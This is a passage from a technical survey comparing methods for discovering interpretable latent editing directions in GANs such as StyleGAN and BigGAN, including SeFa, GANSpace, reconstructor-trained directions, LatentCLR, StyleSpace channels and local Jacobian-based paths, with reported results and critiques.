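The variance of y combines both influences, and here it gives the same order as GANSpace. If the codes had a variance of 4 along coordinate 2 instead of 16, GANSpace would still rank that coordinate first, but the variances of y would be 9 for coordinate 1 and 4 for coordinate 2, which matches SeFa's order.

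SeFa's ranking also does not measure how far an edit can go. Real codes may hardly vary along its top direction, and then even a short step leaves the region the synthesis network was trained on. This is a realistic risk in W, where the codes near any given point spread over only a small part of the 512 dimensions.

GANSpace and unnormalized SeFa should find the same directions in a linear layer that receives the latent code straight from an isotropic Gaussian, as in BigGAN. Every direction in Z has a variance of 1, so the covariance of y is AAᵀ. With a large enough sample, PCA on y followed by GANSpace's regression back to the latent space gives the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are the directions SeFa finds.

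Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues criticize GANSpace because its directions are not perpendicular. At a linear first layer, the departure from perpendicular should shrink to sampling noise. They also report that their method is much faster on a version of BigGAN that produces 512 × 512 images, taking 327 milliseconds compared with 14 hours for GANSpace. On StyleGAN, though, GANSpace is fast enough that speed is hardly a reason to prefer SeFa.

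*OptGAN* claims more broadly that SeFa, GANSpace and ordinary PCA typically give almost identical results if GANSpace has enough samples. Part of the argument is that SeFa is roughly PCA on the weights. If each row of A is a data point, AᵀA is the covariance matrix of the rows up to a constant factor, except that PCA subtracts the average row first.

PCA subtracts the average row and SeFa does not, which can change the order of the directions. In the example with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the average row is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). PCA then ranks (1, −1) first and finds no variance along (1, 1), the reverse of SeFa's order. This example is extreme because it has only two rows. A real layer has hundreds, and if their average is near zero, SeFa and PCA on the weights will give nearly the same directions.

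The experiment behind the claim uses DiverGAN, a text-to-image GAN. *OptGAN* applies GANSpace to 10,000 outputs of DiverGAN's first dense layer and compares the leading components with those from SeFa and PCA. On birds and everyday scenes, the edits look almost the same, apart from some reversed signs. But SeFa and GANSpace ought to agree here, because DiverGAN feeds a Gaussian code directly into that layer. The result does not carry over to StyleGAN, where GANSpace analyses the learned distribution of W.

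### Computing a chosen edit

The weights can also give a direction for an edit that the user specifies in advance. BigGAN's first layer produces a grid of 4 × 4 positions, and Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues reason that shifting this grid by one position should move the object by about a quarter of the image. If P is the matrix that performs the shift, they want a direction q for which

A(z + q) + b ≈ P(Az + b)

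on average over all codes. The codes average to zero, so the best q is the one that brings Aq closest to (P − I)b, where I is the identity matrix. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. (They leave out the column at the edge of the grid, which has nothing to shift in from outside.) Zooming works the same way with a different P.

Unlike SeFa's directions, q depends on the biases b. In measurements with an object detector, these edits moved and resized objects about as much as directions from an earlier method that needs training, and the calculation is about 10,000 times faster. The method only works for changes that can be written as an operation on the grid, which excludes changes to age or smiles.

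### Comparison with supervised directions

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which learns its directions from labels, using a progressive GAN trained on celebrity faces. They moved 2,000 random faces along each direction and measured how an attribute classifier's scores changed.

| Direction | Method | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | InterFaceGAN | 0.53 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
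| Pose | SeFa | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gender | InterFaceGAN | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Age | InterFaceGAN | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Age | SeFa | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Glasses | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Glasses | SeFa | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
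| Smile | InterFaceGAN | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.60 |
| Smile | SeFa | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.16 | 0.42 |

For pose, SeFa is nearly as good as the supervised method, which is impressive for a calculation that uses no images. For gender, its effect is nearly as strong, but it changes other attributes much more. SeFa's gender direction raises the age score by 0.46, which is more than its age direction does.

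SeFa has no glasses direction for this generator. Its glasses and gender rows contain identical numbers, so the best available direction for adding glasses was the gender direction. In the paper's text, age and glasses share a direction, which doesn't match its table. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large variation, so a method that looks for the largest changes misses them. Labels helped only somewhat, since InterFaceGAN's glasses direction also changed gender more than glasses.

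Shen and Zhou compare SeFa with InterFaceGAN on StyleGAN using only example images. SeFa did find a direction for glasses in this model, and they used it to remove glasses from real photographs. It also found directions for hair colour, brightness and different styles of bangs, for which InterFaceGAN would have needed new classifiers.

A later paper, *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), finds directions that change any chosen region of the image, so that large changes such as head pose do not mask changes to small features. It does this by maximizing a generalized Rayleigh quotient, a ratio of two quadratic functions of n. SeFa's objective, ‖An‖²/‖n‖², is the simplest such ratio. The regional method needs no annotated images, but the user has to choose the region.

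### Comparison with unsupervised methods

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ faces.

| | GANSpace | SeFa |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 7.43 | 7.36 |
| Change in attribute score (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Preferred by users | 41% | 59% |

Shen and Zhou give little weight to the FID scores, because both methods use the same generator and edit it in the same way. Users judged 2,000 edits and chose the method that changed the requested attribute more adequately. A 59% share is too large to be chance if the judgments are independent, but they probably aren't, since many edits must share the same few directions. Like the users' question, the other measure favours a strong effect on the target attribute, so it depends on how far each method moved the latent code. Neither measures whether everything else stayed the same. The only evidence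 on that is a set of example images, in which SeFa preserved skin colour and identity better when turning the head.

The comparison with Info-PGGAN, a progressive GAN trained with InfoGAN's reward, is weaker still. In the examples, turning the head with Info-PGGAN also changed the hair colour, while SeFa's edit was cleaner. But Shen and Zhou report no measurements, and they could not show the same faces for both methods because Info-PGGAN is a separately trained network.

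SeFa's results were less favourable in an independent test. *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied SeFa to StyleGAN2 faces and measured how strongly each edit correlated with six attributes, including the person's identity. The correlations for each edit were scaled to add up to 1. The glasses edit correlated more with identity (0.27) than with glasses (0.23), and the age edit correlated more with identity (0.43) than with age (0.22). The smile edit did best, with a score of 0.61 for smile.

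Song and colleagues blame the unequal singular values of A. They argue that several attributes end up crowded into the first few directions because those directions have by far the largest effects. To fix this, they replaced each A with a matrix that has ten singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, then fine-tuned the generator for about 1% of its original training. The glasses score rose to 0.88 and the age score to 0.67, while FID barely changed, from 4.48 to 4.40.

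The improvement is large, but equal singular values can't fully explain it. They make every rotation of the ten directions equally good by SeFa's criterion, so the weights no longer determine a particular set. Song and colleagues store the ten directions explicitly and initialize them with the singular vectors of the original weights, which are the directions unnormalized SeFa would find in that layer. Much of the gain may come from this starting point, the limit of ten directions or the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning with the Hessian Penalty or OroJaR for the same number of steps also improved the glasses score, to 0.37 and 0.42.

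## Training a set of directions that can be told apart

GANSpace and SeFa find StyleGAN's directions without using any images. Voynov and Babenko instead train a set of directions on the edited images. Their method favours directions whose effects a second network can tell apart, in the hope that people will be able to name such effects.

### How the training works

The generator G stays frozen. Training changes only a matrix A, whose K columns are the directions, and an image-recognition network R, called the reconstructor. Each example takes four steps:

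1. The program draws a latent code z, picks a direction number k at random, and draws a shift ε between −6 and 6. Shifts smaller than 0.5 hardly change the image, so it enlarges them to 0.5.
2. G produces one image from z and another from z + εa_k, where a_k is column k of A.
3. R receives both images and outputs a probability for each of the K directions, along with an estimate ε̂ of the shift.
4. The program adjusts R and A together to reduce the loss.

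The loss is

E[ −log p_k + 0.25·|ε − ε̂| ]

where p_k is the probability that R gave to the correct direction. The left term is the cross-entropy, which is zero when R is certain and right. If R gives the correct direction a probability of 0.5 and estimates a shift of 3 when the true shift was 5, the loss is 0.69 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.19.

Unlike the two networks in a GAN, A and R are trained toward the same goal. R learns to recognize the directions, while A changes them to make them easier to recognize. On handwritten digits, one direction initially changed both the digit and its stroke thickness, but after 100,000 training steps it changed only the thickness.

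### Shortcuts in the training task

If the columns of A can have any length, they grow very long during training. A long enough shift outweighs z, so the edited image is nearly the same for every starting code. R then only has to memorize one image for each direction and sign, which is easy, but the resulting directions are useless for editing.

Voynov and Babenko tried two constraints that prevent this. One gives every column a length of 1. The other makes the columns orthonormal, so they are also perpendicular to each other. Unit-length columns allow more kinds of directions and let K exceed the number of latent dimensions. Orthonormal columns can't duplicate each other, which probably makes the set more varied. Both constraints produced similar directions overall, but orthonormal columns gave more interesting ones for anime faces and BigGAN.

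Even with short columns, a direction can still turn every image into the same picture if the loss has no distance term. The distance term discourages this because R can't estimate the shift if shifts of 3 and 5 produce identical images. Too much weight on the distance term, however, makes most directions similar, for example all zooming. Training may favor zoom because its amount is easy to estimate from a pair of images. On handwritten digits, the weight of the distance term had the following effect.

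| Weight of the distance term | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of directions rated interpretable | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Reconstructor accuracy | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The ratings come from the eleven assessors described earlier, who judged consistency and whether only one property changed. Accuracy is the share of image pairs for which R picks the right direction.

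The number of directions also matters.

| Generator | K | Share rated interpretable | Number rated interpretable | Reconstructor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.58 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.47 | 30 | 0.88 |
| Handwritten digits | 128 | 0.46 | 59 | 0.79 |
| BigGAN | 15 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.99 |
| BigGAN | 30 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.98 |
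| BigGAN | 60 | 0.38 | 23 | 0.92 |
| BigGAN | 90 | 0.75 | 68 | 0.90 |
| BigGAN | 120 | 0.69 | 83 | 0.85 |

With few directions, R can tell them apart so easily that training doesn't make them cleaner. With many directions, the set often contains duplicates, so the 59 interpretable directions for digits are not 59 different edits. R cannot distinguish two exact duplicates, so it identifies them correctly only half the time. An accuracy of 0.79 therefore means that at most 42% of the 128 directions have an exact duplicate. Near-duplicates that look the same to a person could be more common.

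### Ratings against random directions and coordinate axes

In the original experiments, Voynov and Babenko tested spectral-norm GANs, which are earlier and simpler than StyleGAN, on the MNIST handwritten digits and on small anime faces. They also used a progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ and a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, but not StyleGAN. All the directions are in the input space Z, so the results are not direct evidence about W.

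For comparison, they trained a reconstructor on random directions and another on the coordinate axes, without letting the directions change.

| | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random directions | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy, coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, trained directions | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
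| Rated interpretable, random directions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Rated interpretable, coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Rated interpretable, trained directions | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Training clearly helped on digits and anime faces, where almost no random or coordinate directions were interpretable. On celebrity faces, the dataset closest to StyleGAN's usual subject, it raised the share of interpretable directions only from 0.29 to 0.30, a negligible difference with eleven assessors.

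BigGAN's coordinate axes were nearly as interpretable as the trained directions (0.66 compared with 0.69), probably because BigGAN sends different coordinates to different layers, which gives its axes a special role. But the trained directions produced more geometric changes, such as zoom or rotation. The assessors classed 45% of the interpretable trained directions as geometric, compared with 17% of the interpretable axes, or about 37 directions and 13 axes, including any duplicates. Most interpretable random directions were also geometric, but all the geometric ones were zooms.

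Voynov and Babenko also designed an automatic score, direction variation naturalness, to measure whether a direction corresponds to a difference found in real images. They shift random codes by 6 units either way along the direction and train a classifier to tell the two groups of images apart. This classifier then labels real photographs, and a new classifier is trained on those labels alone. The score is the new classifier's accuracy on the generated images. On celebrity faces, the 50 best trained directions averaged 0.82 and the 50 best random ones 0.64, a clearer advantage than in the human ratings. But an entangled direction can also score high. For example, a direction that adds both age and glasses would divide real photographs quite consistently. Random directions on anime faces averaged 0.81, although the assessors found none of them interpretable.

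A person still makes the final choice. Voynov and Babenko sorted the directions by this score and then looked through them by hand, which took about ten minutes for 128 directions.

The edited images stay fairly realistic over the distances used in training. Moving every BigGAN code by 6 units along one of four directions (background removal, lighting, vertical shift and zoom) raised FID from 10.2 to between 11.0 and 15.1. Moving them by 12 units raised it to between 13.0 and 44.2. FID would rise somewhat even if every image stayed realistic, because a set of images that are all zoomed in, for example, doesn't match the variety of the real ones.

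The same researchers later applied the guessing task to StyleGAN2's weights instead of its latent codes. In *Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing*, Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko (2020) shifted the singular values of one convolution layer's weight matrix and had the reconstructor predict which of 64 shifts had been used. They found edits, such as changing the size of a car's wheels or the length of a nose, that they could not reproduce by changing the latent code. Here too, someone has to inspect the 64 results and pick out the useful ones.

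### Removing the background

One BigGAN direction turns the background white and leaves the main object almost unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to make training data for saliency detection, the task of marking which pixels belong to the main object in a photograph. They generated an image, shifted its code along this direction, and labelled every pixel that became nearly white as background. They could make as many labelled images as they needed this way without outlining objects by hand.

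They discarded images where the object filled less than 5% or more than half of the area, then trained a standard segmentation network on the rest. The network's mean absolute error on ECSSD, a benchmark of 1,000 real photographs, was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this competitive with methods that also rely only on class labels such as "goose". The direction fails on images without a clear main object; for the class "coral reef", it blanks the entire picture.

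The background direction is a good example of one that researchers would not have thought to look for, but finding it still took some supervision. Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020) point out in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models* that BigGAN was trained with class labels and that a person picked the direction by eye. They removed both requirements. They switched to BigBiGAN, which learns from ImageNet without labels, and trained 120 directions with the same method.

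To choose among the 120 directions automatically, they looked for one that changes two groups of pixels differently. For each direction, they fitted two colour transformations and assigned each pixel to the one that better predicted its new colour. They kept the 70% of directions with the smallest prediction errors, then chose the one whose two transformations differed most. This direction lightens the object and darkens the background.

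With some filtering of bad masks, and with codes chosen to resemble ImageNet photographs, the label-free version's masks overlapped better with the true masks on ECSSD than the BigGAN version's (0.684 compared with 0.648, where 1 is perfect). Pixel accuracy was about the same, at 0.906 and 0.904. On two other benchmarks, overlap was again better but pixel accuracy was slightly worse. The overlap result is surprising because BigBiGAN's images are much less realistic, with an FID of 23.3 compared with BigGAN's 10.2. But this application needs only one clean direction out of 120, so the result is little evidence about the quality of the other 119.

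### Distinguishable directions can still be mixed

Voynov and Babenko reason that if R can tell the directions apart, they don't interfere with each other and so, "hopefully", each affects only one factor. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Take a generator that draws a shape, with one latent coordinate controlling its brightness and the other its width, each by 1 unit per unit step. Compare these two sets of directions:

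| | Change in brightness | Change in width |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direction 1 | ε | 0 |
| Pure direction 2 | 0 | ε |
| Mixed direction 1 | 0.7ε | 0.7ε |
| Mixed direction 2 | 0.7ε | −0.7ε |

R can distinguish the pure directions by whether the brightness or the width changed, and the mixed directions by whether the shape became wider or narrower as it became brighter. Both tasks are trivial, and R can infer the shift from the size of the change. The loss can reach zero with either pair, so it does not favor the pure one.

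Real generators may break this tie. For instance, a pure change of colour may be easier for a network to recognize than a mixture of colour and shape. Or a mixed edit may look different from one code to the next, which makes it harder to recognize. The results on digits suggest that something like this happens, but the loss does not guarantee it.

In the measurements above, R's accuracy was also not a reliable guide to interpretability. R could tell random directions on anime faces apart 85% of the time, yet the assessors judged none of them interpretable. On celebrity faces, training raised accuracy from 60% to 90% but left the ratings almost unchanged. On digits, removing the distance term left accuracy at 88% but produced far fewer interpretable directions. BigGAN's directions were easiest to tell apart when K was 15, but only 30% of them were interpretable at that setting.

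In *Self-supervised Enhancement of Latent Discovery in GANs*, Sreelatha, Kappiyath and Sumitra (2021) describe the trained directions as "quite entangled" on both celebrity and anime faces. They measured how much each edit changed the scores of attribute classifiers, then divided the sum of squared changes in the intended attributes by the sum for all other attributes. On the same type of progressive GAN, the ratio was 1.43 for the trained directions and 0.64 for SeFa's.

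They then improved both sets with a harder task. Their program makes two images from one code, each time moving the code along all the directions at once by different random amounts. A network then predicts, for each direction, which image was moved further. Training on this task raised the ratio from 1.43 to 3.73 for Voynov and Babenko's directions and from 0.64 to 7.77 for SeFa's. A face recognition program also matched edited faces to the original person more often, in 94% of cases instead of 73% for Voynov and Babenko's directions. Random starting directions reached a ratio of 6.72 with longer training, so Voynov and Babenko's directions, which had already been trained to be distinguishable, were a worse starting point than random ones.

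*WarpedGANSpace* (Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2021) compared the trained directions with GANSpace's on celebrity faces. For each edit, it measured correlations with six properties and scaled these correlations to add up to 1.

| Edit | Share for the intended property, trained directions | Share for the intended property, GANSpace |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the head sideways | 0.24 | 0.27 |
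| Tilting the head up or down | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Race (as a classifier scores it) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Hair | 0.36 | 0.34 |

By this measure, training a set of directions has no clear advantage over PCA. For every edit except the smile, the trained direction correlated more with the person's identity than with the intended property. Part of this correlation with identity is unavoidable, since face recognition scores can drop when the same person turns away. When Tzelepis and colleagues trained curved paths on the same guessing task, reconstructor accuracy rose from 90% to 99.3%, but the identity share for turning the head stayed about the same, at 0.52 compared with 0.51.

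### LatentCLR: comparing the changes directly

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, drop the reconstructor and compare the effects of the directions with each other. Their method uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to make some pairs of items similar and other pairs different. Here the items are changes inside the generator. The program takes a batch of N codes and applies all K edits to each one. It runs the generator only up to a chosen intermediate layer, and subtracts the unedited code's activations from those of the edited code. Let d_ik be the resulting change for code i and edit k. The loss for this change is

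−log( Σ_{j≠i} exp(sim(d_ik, d_jk)/τ) / Σ_j Σ_{l≠k} exp(sim(d_ik, d_jl)/τ) )

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two changes, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in angle. The top of the fraction compares the effects of the same edit on different codes, and the bottom compares the effects of different edits.

For example, take two codes, two edits and τ = 0.5. If one edit changes both codes in similar ways, with a cosine of 0.9 between the changes, and the other edit's changes are perpendicular to these, the loss is −log(6.05/2) = −1.11. If the cosine between the two edits' changes were 0.5 instead, the loss would be −log(6.05/5.44) = −0.11, which is worse.

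This objective is stricter than the guessing game. A reconstructor can learn to recognize an edit that looks different on different codes, whereas LatentCLR rewards an edit for changing every code's activations in the same direction. LatentCLR also doesn't need a distance term, since every edit in a batch has the same length. Training is quick because it runs the generator only up to an intermediate layer and doesn't train an image-recognition network. On two graphics cards, it took about 12 minutes for StyleGAN2 and 20 for BigGAN.

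In its simplest form, LatentCLR learns one fixed vector per edit, as Voynov and Babenko do. It can also compute the direction from the latent code z with a matrix or a small neural network, then scale it to a set length. The fixed version still finds common edits such as zoom, rotation and background removal. The neural network version found three different kinds of smile in StyleGAN2 faces.

The objection about mixed directions applies equally to LatentCLR. Its loss depends only on the angles between changes, and rotating all the changes together doesn't change those angles. The pure and mixed pairs in the example above therefore have the same loss. Setting K too high also produces repeated directions, as it does with a reconstructor.

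Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, likewise found that a contrastive loss worked better than a classifier in their system. However, they warn that many latent directions have the same meaning, so the loss pushes some of these apart by mistake.

### What LatentCLR found

Yüksel and colleagues trained 32 BigGAN directions on one class, a songbird called the bulbul, and applied them to other classes. The zoom direction also worked on a trench coat, rotation on a goose, and background removal on a teapot. A direction that made the bird sit on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up.

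They asked 100 people whether each direction caused an obvious change and whether the change was meaningful. The paper reports that 82% of directions were meaningful, but it counts "maybe" as a yes and seems to have swapped the results of the two questions. Counting only definite yes answers, people found 14.4 of the 32 directions (45%) meaningful on average. Nobody asked them whether a direction changed only one thing, so this figure can't be compared with Voynov and Babenko's ratings.

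For StyleGAN2 faces, they trained 100 directions and measured how far the edits moved three classifier scores.

| | Unedited faces | GANSpace | SeFa | LatentCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More smile | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Less smile | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Older | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Younger | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| More lipstick | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Less lipstick | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

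LatentCLR is about as effective as the methods that need no such training. The table shows only how strongly each edit affects its target, and the methods' step sizes have no common unit. The evidence that LatentCLR is less entangled is a set of example images, in which GANSpace's rotation of a husky also made its tongue stick out. LatentCLR is not compared with Voynov and Babenko's directions.

*NoiseCLR* (Dalva and Yanardag, 2023) applied the contrastive idea to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, by comparing how each direction changes the noise that the model predicts at a given step. It learned 100 directions for faces from about 100 unlabelled photographs in roughly seven hours. A later method, *SliderSpace* (2025), finds 64 directions for a concept in under two hours and uses a language model to name them.

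### Chest scans

Unsupervised methods suit medical images because labeling requires a radiologist's time. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) used Voynov and Babenko's method on 246,016 slices from the chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They trained a small GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them. Both models had 32 latent dimensions.

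Every setup produced the same eight directions, with varying degrees of entanglement. They control width, height, size, rotation, vertical position in the image, thickness, breast size, and position along the body. Moving along the last direction turns a slice into one from higher or lower in the chest, although both models were trained only on separate two-dimensional slices. None of the directions relates to disease, but the person who labelled them had no formal training in reading medical images and could have missed subtler directions.

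Using 100 directions instead of 32 reduced entanglement, and orthonormal columns increased it. For the GAN with 100 directions, the ResNet reconstructor was more accurate than the much simpler LeNet (95.2% compared with 93.1%), but more of the directions trained with LeNet were easy to interpret. The VAE's directions were easier to tell apart than the GAN's in every setup, even though its images were far less realistic (an FID of 93.9 compared with 33.4). Schön and colleagues could not find a good automatic measure of interpretability, so they had no principled way to choose a reconstructor or decide when to stop training.

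## Single style channels, local directions and curved paths

Most of the directions described so far are fixed vectors that a user adds to any latent code. In W, such a vector changes nearly every style value in each layer where it is applied, because every style value depends on all 512 numbers in w. The same vector can also have different effects on different faces, and a long straight step can leave the region where the generator was trained. Researchers have responded by editing single style values, computing new directions for each image, and following curved paths.

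### Editing one style value

In StyleGAN2, each style value, or channel, scales one feature map. A generator for 1024 × 1024 images has 9,088 style channels. The main convolutions use 6,048, and the small layers that convert features into colours use the other 3,040. *StyleSpace Analysis* calls the space of all these values StyleSpace, or S.

A single w determines all 9,088 values, so the combinations available from W form a 512-dimensional slice of S. Changing one channel alone almost always produces a combination outside this slice. Editing single channels allows finer control than editing in W, but training does not guarantee that the resulting image will be realistic.

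To compare S with the other latent spaces, the StyleSpace team generated 500,000 faces and scored them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, then trained models to predict these attributes from the latent codes. A space scores high on disentanglement if each coordinate matters for only one attribute, and high on completeness if each attribute depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

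| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| W+ (separate test) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| S (separate test) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The separate test gave every layer its own random w, which produces less natural faces, and covered 25 attributes.

These scores measure disentanglement along the coordinate axes of each space, not along arbitrary directions. Z was bound to score badly because its distribution gives the axes no special role. W could contain clean directions at an angle to its axes, as in the first toy generator, and still score low. In S the axes have a special role, since each one scales a single feature map. So S is the best of these spaces for finding single coordinates that control single attributes, but the table doesn't rule out good directions in W.

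### Finding the useful channels

To find channels that affect only one part of the image, the StyleSpace team computes a gradient map for each channel. This is a 32 × 32 grid that shows how strongly each part of the image responds to the channel. A segmentation network, which learned from labelled images, marks regions such as hair and mouth. If a region covers M cells, the program takes the M cells with the strongest gradients and counts how many of them, O, fall inside the region. The channel's score for that region is

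O / M²

Dividing by M² favours small regions. An overlap of 15 cells in a 20-cell region scores 0.0375, while an overlap of 75 cells in a 100-cell region scores 0.0075. A channel counts as local if the same region scores highest in most of 1,000 images, and at least twice as often as any other region.

For faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 main channels (31%) were local, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. More than half of the local face channels controlled clothes or hair. None of the colour-conversion channels were local. The team judged that between four and ten of the ten most local channels for each region of the face images had a meaningful effect. Separate channels control whether an ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring.

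A different search starts from example images of one attribute, such as gray hair. For each channel, the program measures how many standard deviations each example lies from the overall average. It then scores the channel by dividing the mean of these distances by their spread. If the distances for gray-haired faces have a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the channel scores 4. Usually 10 to 30 examples are enough, whereas InterFaceGAN used thousands.

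The team used 1,000 examples per attribute to search for single-channel controls for 26 attributes, and found them for 16, including gender, smiling and gray hair. They found none for the other ten, which include "young" and "chubby". Wrinkles, glasses and gray hair each have their own channels, so making a face older means changing several at once.

The style values exist without labels, but finding the useful ones requires a segmentation network or example images, and a person still checks the results. *StyleSpace Analysis* also uses classifiers in its evaluation.

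### Attribute dependency

Earlier comparisons of editing methods were hard to interpret because the methods moved the code by different amounts. StyleSpace Analysis avoids this with a measure called attribute dependency, for which lower values are better. It takes faces that show little of the target attribute and edits each one until a classifier's score for the target has changed by a fixed amount. It then measures how much the scores for all other attributes have changed, in standard deviations. For example, if there are three other attributes and their scores change by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean dependency is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.3.

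Single channels had lower mean and maximum dependency than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN directions for gender, gray hair and lipstick, at every edit strength tested. They also changed the person's identity less. However, the comparison covers only three attributes, all of which have a suitable channel.

Classifier errors affect the measure. The lipstick classifier, for example, can fail to recognize lipstick on a man, so the team uses changes in its score instead of its final classification. But if an age classifier relies partly on hair colour, even an edit that only turns hair gray will appear to change age.

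Editing a real photograph requires first finding a code that reproduces it. When the team searched for codes in S, they got the closest copies but the least natural edits, and searching in W had the opposite result. They got a better compromise by training a network to estimate the S code, then refining its estimate for only 50 steps.

### Directions computed for one image

Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, compute the Jacobian of the whole generator at one latent code z and use its leading singular vectors as editing directions. They recompute the Jacobian after a small step, so the path can curve.

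The strongest direction had different effects on four starting faces. It turned the head of one, changed the gender of another, and altered hair length and hair colour in the other two. The effect can also change along a single path. In a generator trained on simple shapes, one path shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged the heart and began to rotate it. The generator had only three latent numbers, fewer than the properties that vary in the data, so it could not give each property its own coordinate.

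Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) use the Jacobian of the mapping network alone in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*. Its singular vectors in W are the directions in which w moves most when z changes slightly. They prove that finding these directions is equivalent to running PCA on the codes immediately around w, so the method is a local version of GANSpace. One calculation takes about 0.05 seconds on an ordinary graphics card, while they report that Ramesh and colleagues' method took hours per image.

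Long edits of up to 12 units in W with GANSpace and SeFa badly damaged the faces and sharply raised FID. Edits along the local directions did much less damage and raised FID much less. Part of the FID gap may reflect lost variety rather than lost realism, because a fixed direction moves every face the same way, while local directions differ between faces.

### How far local directions agree

Choi and colleagues also measured how much the local directions change from place to place in W. At each code, the k strongest directions span a k-dimensional subspace. Two such subspaces are related by k principal angles θ₁ to θ_k, which are all zero if the subspaces coincide. The distance between them is

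√( θ₁² + … + θ_k² )

For example, two planes that meet along a line at an angle of 30° have principal angles of 0° and 30°, so the distance between them is 30°.

On StyleGAN2 faces, the average distances came out in this order, from smallest to largest:

1. between the local subspaces at two neighbouring codes
2. between a local subspace and GANSpace's components
3. between a local subspace and SeFa's directions
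4. between the local subspaces at two random codes
5. between two completely random subspaces

Local directions are thus nearly the same for neighbouring codes and quite different for distant ones, though still more alike than chance would make them. GANSpace captures some of this shared orientation. Its position in the list is not surprising, because an average is usually closer to each item than two items are to each other. (With another distance, which depends only on the largest angle, SeFa was slightly further from the local subspaces than these were from each other.)

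Choi and colleagues conclude that any global direction in W can have only limited success, but the measurement doesn't quite prove this. Two subspaces can share one direction exactly, perhaps the one for age, and still be far apart because their other directions differ. Two identical subspaces can also contain different sets of meaningful directions.

Choi and colleagues tested the connection with actual edits in their 2022 study of the mapping network. Their measure of tilt, Distortion, is the average subspace distance between random codes divided by the average between neighbouring codes, with both scaled for the number of dimensions. They compared each mapping layer's Distortion with how much worse the FID was for GANSpace's top direction than for the top local direction. The correlations in three StyleGAN2 models were 0.98, 0.81 and 0.70. Each is based on at most eight layers, so the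 exact values mean little, but in all three models fixed directions tend to do more damage where local ones vary more.

On StyleGAN2 faces, the layer just before W had an even lower Distortion than W. In examples, opening the mouth with GANSpace also lengthened the nose in W, but not in that earlier layer. Local directions can also contribute to a better global set, which *Finding the global semantic representation in GAN through Frechet Mean* (2022) looks for by taking the Fréchet mean of the local subspaces. This mean extends the ordinary average to curved spaces by finding the point with the smallest total squared distance to the points being averaged.

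### Keeping the meaning along a path

A local direction is only valid near its starting code. For larger edits, *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* divides the edit into short steps. After each step, the method recomputes the local directions and follows the one most similar to the previous direction.

The team tried this for ageing, starting from a direction that another method had derived from the word "old". Moving in a straight line along that direction added only wrinkles, and the image soon broke down. Using the direction only to choose the first step kept the images realistic, but the person did not necessarily get older. The best results came from comparing the local directions with the "old" direction again at every step, so that the local geometry kept the face realistic and the "old" direction kept the edit on ageing.

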